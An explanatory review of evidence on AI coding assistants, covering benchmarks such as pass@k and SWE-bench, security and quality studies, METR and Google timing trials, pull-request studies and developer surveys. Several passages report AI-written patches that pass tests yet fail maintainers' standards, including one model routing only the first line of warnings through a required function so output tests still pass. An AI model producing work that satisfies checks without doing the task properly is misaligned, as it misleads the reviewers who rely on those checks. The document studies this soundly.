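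The evidence for this prediction is thin. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs, not on people checking code. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were common, but it switched between checking almost everything and almost nothing instead of adjusting gradually.

The same test more clearly supports another of Lijo's predictions, that too much trust makes work faster but worse. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In the worked example, a person who overestimates a model's reliability by the same factor saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. An experiment that times people only until they submit their programs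 records the saving but misses the loss, unless the researchers also test the programs.

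## Whether the finished programs are correct

Whether a finished program is correct depends on how often the tool returns faulty code and how often the programmer finds and fixes the faults. Benchmarks measure only the tool's code. If programmers check less carefully as the tool improves, finished programs can contain as many faults as before.

For a single request:

chance of a fault in the finished code = chance of a faulty answer × chance that the programmer misses the fault

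The table applies this to 100 requests, with made-up numbers.

| | Weaker model | Better model, same checking | Better model, weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults the programmer finds and fixes | 24 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 4 (40%) |
| Faults left in the finished code | 6 | 2 | 6 |

If a better model makes 10 mistakes instead of 30, but the programmer misses 60% of them instead of 20%, six faults remain either way. The risk also grows with the number of pieces in a program. If each piece has a 6% chance of containing a leftover fault, a program with five independent pieces has a 27% chance of containing at least one.

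Programmers also make mistakes, in code they write by hand and when they fit generated code into a program. Researchers therefore have to compare finished programs, not just the tool's output.

### What each measure misses

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked people to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. The AI assistant often suggested a check along these lines:

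`if path.startswith("/safedir"): return open(path)`

This opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and blocks `/home/notes.txt`, but it also allows `/safedir/../home/notes.txt` because that path starts with `/safedir`. The `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads outside `/safedir`.

This line could easily score highly on an overlap measure such as BLEU, which compares short runs of words and symbols, because a secure reference answer might differ only by a command that finds where the path really leads. A later measure, CodeBLEU, also compares the structure of the code and the way data moves through it. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that CodeBLEU agrees better than BLEU with programmers' own scores. But it still measures resemblance to a reference answer, as does counting the characters someone would have to change.

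Unit tests would catch the fault only if one of them used a path containing `..`. They can also reject good code, for example over the wording of an error message. Researchers often hide the tests so that nobody can write code just to pass them, but then a sensible program can fail because the tests check a requirement missing from the task description.

Marks reflect only what the marking scheme lists, and the scheme for the scatter plot in the 2021 experiment had no points for code that another programmer could easily change.

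Security reviewers would look for the `..` problem directly, but they don't judge whether the program does its job. Perry and colleagues, for example, counted some solutions as secure even though they did not work. A project's maintainers can consider all of this, along with readability and fit with the existing code, but they often disagree about what is good enough.

### Pass@k and the Python benchmarks

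The usual benchmark score for generated code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs from a model passes all the tests for a problem. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex estimated it by having the model write a larger number of programs, n, and counting how many of them pass, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct program. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

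Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Pass@5 estimates the chance that at least one of five programs passes. There are 252 ways to choose five programs out of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failing programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%, but on average it underestimates the true chance.

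The 29% first-attempt score mentioned earlier is Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. GPT-3, without the extra training on code, solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% of them at least once. That figure overstates the help a programmer would get, since they would have to find the right program among 100 without the hidden tests. Repeated attempts are more useful to a coding agent that writes its own tests, but it will miss any fault those tests don't catch.

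Researchers have since moved on to harder tests, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from popular Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. A model gets a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reported that the model Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% by June 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concludes that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of models' abilities, because of design faults and contamination (models having seen test material in training). OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, and leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests reject working code because they require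 details the task never mentions, while others accept incomplete code because they check too little. By that estimate, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

Scores are much lower on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of tasks drawn from companies' own systems, with solutions that are not on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, though, and they cover work such as billing and tax calculations, often across several services, so the low score could reflect harder tasks as much as unfamiliar code.

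### Security and confidence with an assistant

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant based on Codex and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The analysis covers five tasks, three of them in Python. The table shows the share of each group whose answers were correct and secure. Shares that the paper does not state are sums of the categories in its results.

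| Task | Language | Correct, with assistant | Correct, without | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in one folder | Python | 45% | 36% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas | C | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

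Across all five tasks, 19% of the assistant group's answers were secure, compared with 31% of the control group's. The groups differed less in how often their code worked, which was 47% of answers for the assistant group and 53% for the control group.

The abstract says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but the evidence from the paper's adjusted analysis is a little weaker. After adjusting for security training, student status and programming experience, the odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with the assistant, with a 95% interval from 72% lower to 2% higher (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant difference after correcting for the fact that five tasks were tested.

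The paper also reports the database result inconsistently. In the text, 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection (p = 0.041), an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. In the results table, the control group's figure is 21%, or three people instead of one. With three, the difference would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.32). The assistant probably did make code less secure overall, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

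The results on confidence show how faults ended up in the submitted programs. For every task, people with the assistant believed on average that their answers were more secure than the control group believed theirs to be. One participant asked for code to sign a message and received an insecure answer that worked except for a missing import. The participant added the import, wrote tests and submitted the program when they passed, but the tests could only show that the code ran correctly.

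People who submitted secure programs tended to trust the assistant less, and 87% of the secure answers in the assistant group had needed substantial editing. This doesn't prove that distrust makes code safer, because someone who already knows about file-path attacks and encryption will both trust the assistant less and write better code.

Other early results were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a C programming experiment in which people with an assistant introduced 10% more security bugs than the control group. It also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Current models may well avoid the mistakes Codex made, but a programmer who tests only whether the code runs would still miss any that remain.

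### GitHub's trial of code quality

In 2024 GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran a trial whose results favoured the tool. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and gave Copilot to some of them at random. The developers wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and GitHub checked their code with ten unit tests. There were 202 valid submissions, 104 with Copilot and 98 without.

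Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests (p < 0.01). This is a relative figure, so it does not show what share of them passed. Pass rates of 15% with Copilot and 10% without it would give roughly the same result as 90% and 59%.

Developers who had passed all the tests then reviewed submissions without knowing which ones came from Copilot users. They found 4.63 "code errors" per program with Copilot and 5.35 without it. GitHub defines code errors as problems such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and excludes faults that stop a program from working. The reviewers also rated programs written with Copilot 2.5% to 4.2% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness, and were 5% more likely to approve them.

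These differences are statistically significant but small, and GitHub's account of the review is confusing. It says each submission had at least ten reviewers, which would take at least 2,020 reviews for 202 submissions, but it counts only 1,293. It also describes the reviewers as "the 25 developers" whose code passed every test. If only 25 people had passed, a 53% advantage could easily have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.2), so the reviewers were presumably only some of those who passed.

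The developer Dan Cîmpianu criticised the trial soon after it came out. Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reports that he thought the task was simple and probably well covered in Copilot's training data, and that the reviews were not rigorous enough. Neowin's *GitHub's claims under scrutiny over Copilot's questionable code quality metrics* reports that he also objected to using participants as reviewers.

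The objection to the reviews is fair, but it does not affect the unit tests, which are the trial's most useful result. The objection to the task matters less for everyday Python than for software in general, because many everyday jobs are also simple and familiar. If a Copilot user's standard web server passes more tests, it is still a better program. The result may not carry over to unusual jobs, for which the model has fewer examples.

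The trial also does not contradict the findings on security, because it used a later tool and more experienced people and did not include a security review. Other Python results are mixed. *Echoes of AI* reports that the ANZ Bank experiment found fewer bugs with Copilot, while Weber and colleagues had found no measurable effect on correctness with earlier tools.

### Whether other developers can change the code

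A program may work and still be hard to change. *Echoes of AI* tested whether using an AI assistant makes this more likely. The experiment used Java and ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other people one of these programs to develop further without AI. If AI had made the code harder to change, those who started from AI-assisted programs should have taken longer or produced worse code than the rest.

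The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that penalises features such as deeply nested code. CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, employs the lead researcher, Markus Borg.

This is evidence against severe damage but not against modest harm. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75. With that number, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The times are also rough, because many participants took breaks and 67 people across the two phases estimated their own times to the nearest half hour.

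Only programs that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the comparison excludes AI-assisted programs that never worked. Such failures do not seem to have been more common with AI. Of those who started the first task, 38 of 67 in the AI group and 38 of 70 in the other group submitted a working solution. Participants chose their group by how they preferred to work, so this is weaker evidence than the random comparison.

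A single task may also be too short for problems to build up. *Echoes of AI* cites a later study of 806 GitHub projects, in which adopting Cursor led to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checking tools.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

With a coding agent, a person may see the code only when it is finished. In METR's study of such code, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) that five AI models had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had accepted. They did not know which patches came from people and which from AI models.

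The reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches. METR treats 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (95% interval about 19 to 30). Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

The adjustment for human patches is uncertain because the 68% comes from a sample of 47, which gives a margin of about 13 points either way. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. A model with a score of 50% could have a true score anywhere from 42% to 62%. The human patches also had an advantage because developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems in the models' patches.

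The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others that had passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem. Only the second group is incorrect in the ordinary sense, so the 24 points do not measure how many programs were wrong.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and turned their reasons for rejecting a patch into grading rules. One rule checks that the agent's own tests fail on the old, faulty code, because tests that pass there would not have detected the fault.

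In one C++ task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a log file, the log will contain only the first line of each long warning. The patch fails the maintainer's rules for this reason.

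METR's study doesn't establish whether newer models narrow the gap between passing tests and being approved. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The faults did become less serious in one step, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, when many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025.

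In more recent results from FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The revision makes the comparison inexact, but newer models seem to write more acceptable code. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter rules, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. The two strongest models scored 9 to 11 points lower on version 2.0 than on the revised version, while the other six scored 19 to 27 points lower.

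The share of acceptable patches is at least as high as the score, because a patch that breaks any essential rule scores zero and an acceptable one can still lose points for minor faults. The scores therefore don't show that maintainers would reject more than half of the patches. Cognition is the only source of these results. The figures on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, come from Cognition's leaderboard.

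The FrontierCode tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, and their descriptions leave more for the model to work out. The difference between the 45.5% and 95% scores therefore doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and getting approval. Measuring that gap for current models would require repeating METR's review with patches from those models.

Many of the maintainers' objections would not matter for an everyday script. A program that draws one chart doesn't have to match a project's coding style, and its author may never open it again. But it also has no maintainer to review it and usually no tests, so if the chart leaves out some of the data, probably only the person who asked for it would notice.

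## Trials in working codebases

Maintaining a large software project is very different from writing a short script. Maintainers know the code well, other people review their changes, and a single task can take hours. Few trials have measured how AI tools affect this kind of work, and none of the main ones used only Python.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the best-known of these trials, which METR ran with the tools available between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Of the 246 tasks, 57 were in Python libraries such as scikit-learn, and at least 95 were in JavaScript or Haskell projects.

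The developers listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split long jobs into tasks of about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could still use a search engine. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

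Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, AI could not look more productive just because someone had used it to split one job into three. METR estimated its effect with this regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + remainder

`AI` is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Because the model uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. The published result implies a β of about 0.174, which means tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The forecast adjusts for difficulty. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. Without the adjustment, the estimated slowdown would be 34%.

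Neither the developers nor the outside experts had expected a slowdown on average. The table compares the result with both groups' forecasts and with what the developers believed afterwards.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 min |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 min |
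| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 min |
| Measured | +19% | 119 min |

After many hours of using AI, the developers still thought it had saved them time, perhaps because some of the work felt easier. But their forecasts were somewhat informative, since AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to cut the time by a third or more.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

METR examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was often unusable, and the models lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the model had no information about what data the code would meet, so it could not tell that one odd-looking line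 had to stay to support older versions. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and started again by hand.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar, and on those they could do without looking anything up. By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code is saved to a project's history) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. METR warns that these comparisons rest on too few tasks to be more than suggestive. But if familiarity explains much of the slowdown, the result is weak evidence of how AI would affect an analyst who has to look up half the commands in a new script. METR also says its findings are compatible with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

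### Objections to the trial

The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before and for those new to it, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. However, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. One person's result isn't enough to show whether long practice helps, and METR points out that a regular user may also have become slower at working without AI.

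Several other objections have good answers:

- **Developers timed themselves.** On tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures.
- **Some tasks went unfinished.** Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among those who completed everything, the slowdown was 21%.
- **Some people broke the rules.** METR found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings where the developer was supposed to work without it. That would tend to make the two conditions look more alike, not create a slowdown.

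Whether developers did more work with AI is less clear. They wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast length, although this could be chance (p = 0.16). If they also built more, some of the extra time was useful. But longer code can do the same job, and developers who said AI led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

The experiment may also have encouraged people to use AI too much. According to a chart caption in the paper, the slowdown was greater among developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, but the analysis in the text found no clear effect. Developers could also choose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved the ones without AI for when they were fresh. None of them reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

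The trial included only 16 developers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for them, but the interval mainly reflects variation between tasks, so it understates how much the result might differ with other developers. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. I think the slowdown is credible for this group and these tools, but its exact size is doubtful, and the tools have since changed a great deal.

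### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on this trial, which covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. METR does not break down the results by programming language.

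The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither difference is statistically significant. Some people online presented the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity gain, but the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR had not claimed this.

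The change between the two trials, from 19% more time to 18% less, is more striking than either new figure. It would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) if the estimates were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same ten people took part in both trials. The other six participants in the first trial did not return, and they may differ from those who did. The tools probably did improve for this group, but the trial does not establish by how much.

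### Why METR distrusts the new figures

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do so on about half of their tasks, and METR found that a growing share of developers refused. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI. If they were right, the trial lost the developers with the largest time savings.

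METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made refusals more common, because developers who disliked working without AI had less reason to put up with it. It also makes the trials harder to compare, because the pay changed along with the tools.

Developers who joined the trial could still choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

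Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six would take 105 minutes and four would take 40. The developer expects the large savings on those four and withholds some of those tasks.

| High-gain tasks withheld | Average time with AI for the tasks submitted | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 min | 21% less time |
| Two | 89 min | 11% less time |
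| Three | 96 min | 4% less time |
| All four | 105 min | 5% more time |

AI saves this developer 21% of the time needed for all ten tasks, but the trial could show almost no saving, or even a slowdown, because it includes only the tasks the developer submits. Random assignment does not correct this, since it can balance only the submitted tasks. A larger trial would not correct it either, because it would only give a more precise estimate for the wrong set of tasks.

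Withholding tasks distorts the estimate more when developers can predict where AI helps. In the 2025 study they badly misjudged its average effect but had some idea of which tasks suited it, and the same seems to be true of the follow-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the follow-up data (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving. If the withheld tasks were similar to those, leaving them out lowered the estimated speedup.

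Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one completed none of them. Suppose four tasks would take 50, 60, 70 and 300 minutes without AI, an average of 120. If the developer gives up on the longest, the recorded average falls to 60. Four similar tasks that average 80 minutes with AI would then appear to take 33% longer than by hand, although AI had cut the average time by 33%. Adjusting for the forecasts would correct this only if the developer had expected the longest task to take about 300 minutes.

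METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true savings, and thinks the error is limited because the problems affected a minority of developers and tasks. This is a reasonable judgement about the missing developers and tasks, but another problem could bias the estimates in either direction.

### Timing someone who uses agents

By late 2025, many developers were using coding agents. Some did something else while an agent worked on a task, and they told METR that this made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

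Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, works on another task for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Doing the task by hand would take 50 minutes. The reported time with AI is 60% shorter than that if the developer counts only the 20 minutes of attention, but 20% longer if they count the full hour.

Suppose a developer finishes a program in an hour but works on it for only 20 minutes, spending the rest of the time on another task. The hour matters to a colleague who is waiting for the program, while the 20 minutes matter more to an employer who pays for the developer's time. The 20 minutes may be too low, because switching between tasks can slow down the other task. If developers in the same trial count their time differently, the average has no clear meaning. A researcher could avoid this by timing a whole day's work,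 but would then need a way to compare the value of everything the developer finished.

Some developers also said that agents had changed the kinds of task they chose, or that the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of tests or documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Comparing completion times does not measure either of these effects.

### Giving everyone the same task

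Researchers can stop participants from withholding tasks by choosing the task for them. Google had done this in the trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*. In June and July 2024, it recruited 96 of its own engineers, all proficient in C++, and randomly assigned them to work with or without three AI features: an autocomplete assistant, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a box for describing a change in plain English.

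The engineers received ten files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that records messages from an invented product. They also had to update the files that build and test the program, and the task ended when all the tests passed. Google measured time from activity in the code editor and related tools, not from the engineers' own records. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time after adjustment for differences between engineers, although the confidence interval was wide. Those who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

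Developers refusing to work without AI was also less of a concern than in METR's follow-up, because the ban lasted for only one task and Google trained everyone to use the AI features before assigning the groups, partly as an incentive to take part. But one task can't represent a developer's whole job. A different task might have given a much larger or smaller saving, and the interval doesn't account for that.

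The Google engineers worked in familiar surroundings but with unfamiliar code, while METR's first group knew their code extremely well. This could explain why Google's trial found a saving and METR's found a slowdown. The difference in tools probably doesn't explain it, because Google's trial took place earlier. Michels and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even slows developers down, on mature codebases. They note that no study in their review was designed to test this.

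METR's follow-up gives the idea little support. The new developers' projects included newer and smaller ones, but their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may have withheld different tasks. A better test would assign developers both familiar and unfamiliar code in both new and old projects, because familiarity and project age often go together in practice and a trial that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

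METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

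This design avoids making anyone work without AI, prevents participants from withholding tasks, and treats waiting the same way for everyone by counting only active time. But it measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of having AI at all. Compared with working by hand, Fable 5 would have cut the time by 45% if Opus 4.6 had saved nothing, and by about 72% if Opus 4.6 had halved it. The task may also suit AI unusually well, because an agent can measure for itself whether each change makes the program faster.

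### What pull requests can show

Companies can study thousands of developers without setting them a task or asking them to keep records. Most of these studies count pull requests, sets of changes that a developer submits for others to review and add to the project. Cui, Demirer and colleagues counted them in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, who did their ordinary work with or without access to Copilot. The Google paper reports their main result as 26% more pull requests for developers using Copilot.

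Results for individual companies were less clear. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier report by the same team, which estimated increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at the consulting firm Accenture. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, list that report among the experiments that found no significant change. Combining three experiments makes an effect easier to detect, but the combined figure is higher than either company's range, so the third experiment or a change in the analysis must also have raised it.

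A randomized experiment of this kind covers months of normal work and includes benefits that a timed task misses, such as starting a job that the developer would otherwise have put off. It also does not depend on what people believe about their own speed. If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, completing 26% more of them means spending about 21% less time on each.

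A rise in pull requests may not mean more code, because their size can change. A developer who used to submit four changes of 100 lines each week might now submit five of 80 lines, which raises the count by 25% but leaves the amount of code unchanged. A corrected spelling mistake also counts the same as a new payment system, and the time that colleagues spend on reviews is not counted. To avoid such problems, METR defined tasks before assigning which ones could be done with AI. This gives a clearer measure of speed than a pull-request count, which is a broader but vaguer measure of output.

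Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft also counted merged pull requests when they studied the company's early 2026 rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, to engineers who use many programming languages. Engineers chose whether to try the agents, so the researchers used the output of those who never did to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase lasted for the four months of the study. The engineers already had other AI tools, so this is the gain from adding agents to those tools.

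As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened three months earlier. They found a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to 8.6%), so the adopters do not seem to have been improving faster than the others beforehand. That makes the 24% more believable, but some engineers may still have tried an agent because they were about to start work that suited it.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This comparison is weaker because someone who spends a week in meetings will use an agent less and also submit less code, even if the agent has no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks of heavy use.

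Other studies have looked at what happens after developers submit code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so tools that save developers time can create more work for reviewers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software.

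The effect of agents on code reviews may depend on the setting. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same changes appeared in a comparison group of projects with no agent activity, so agents were probably not the cause.

A planned schedule is an even weaker comparison. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one engineer at a Brazilian bank used agents to finish a project in half the time planned for a team of four. The work was in Kotlin, Java and the web framework Angular. The result shows what one experienced person could do, but the plan is only a forecast of how long the team would have taken. The engineer's measured output per hour also rose more than fivefold during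 the project, partly because the bank's scoring system gives more credit for the kind of tasks that came later.

### A trial with social scientists

The newest trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026), studied researchers whose programming is probably closer to everyday Python than the work of METR's developers. Anthropic recruited researchers who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, which it sells. Six months after the trial began, these 400 had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

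Recruiting people who had not adopted agents makes it easier to find a willing control group. It also leaves out enthusiasts like those who refused to join METR's follow-up, so the result may not apply to them. Researchers who had already chosen to use agents produced more research than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

The control group could still use AI. During the trial, 34% of those with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making one agent easier to get, which changed how a fairly small share of people worked. If an agent greatly helped those people and did nothing for the rest, the average would still show only a modest gain. Six months is also a short time to finish a study and write it up, so some of the extra projects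 may still become papers.

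## What developers report and why the reports run positive

Developers' reports on AI tools are usually more positive than the results of timed trials. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But many surveys don't include questions about time, so their high ratings can be accurate even when trial results are disappointing.

### Four different questions

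Researchers who survey developers may ask:

- whether they like the tool, as Butler, Suh and colleagues did in *Dear Diary* (2024), a study of engineers at Microsoft
- whether it helped with a task, as Bird, Ford and colleagues did in *Taking Flight with Copilot*, which describes people's first experiences with the tool
- whether they feel more productive with it, as Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues did in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a survey by GitHub
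- how much time it saves them, as Chen, He and colleagues did in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey at the bank BNY Mellon

Researchers can check only the last answer against measured time, but the questions are easy to confuse.

In a study by Bird and colleagues, five professional Python developers spent about 35 to 40 minutes using Copilot to write a noughts-and-crosses game and a feature that sends an email. All five said that Copilot had contributed to their productivity. None of them did the tasks without it, so their answers reflect how the session felt rather than a measured gain.

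### Approval and doubt in the large surveys

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* found that 32% of respondents were very favourable to using AI at work, 30% somewhat favourable, 15% neutral and 22% unfavourable. Among daily users, 71% were positive. Daily use may make people like AI more, but people who dislike it also have less reason to use it every day.

Most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey put conditions on their trust in AI output. They trusted it when they could easily verify it (48%), for many tasks but not for important decisions (16%), or only for low-risk tasks (16%). Another 12% did not trust it for most tasks, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

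Stack Overflow counts the first three groups and the last as having some trust, and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in one year. The comparison means little because the answer options changed. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Someone who trusts only what they have checked could reasonably have chosen "distrust" in 2025 but would count as trusting in 2026.

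Among the 2025 respondents, 66% also complained of answers that were almost right. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 87% were concerned about the accuracy of agents' output. Yet 70% of those who used agents said that agents saved them time on certain tasks, and 69% said that their productivity had risen. A developer can truthfully say that an agent saves time on certain tasks even if it wastes as much time on others.

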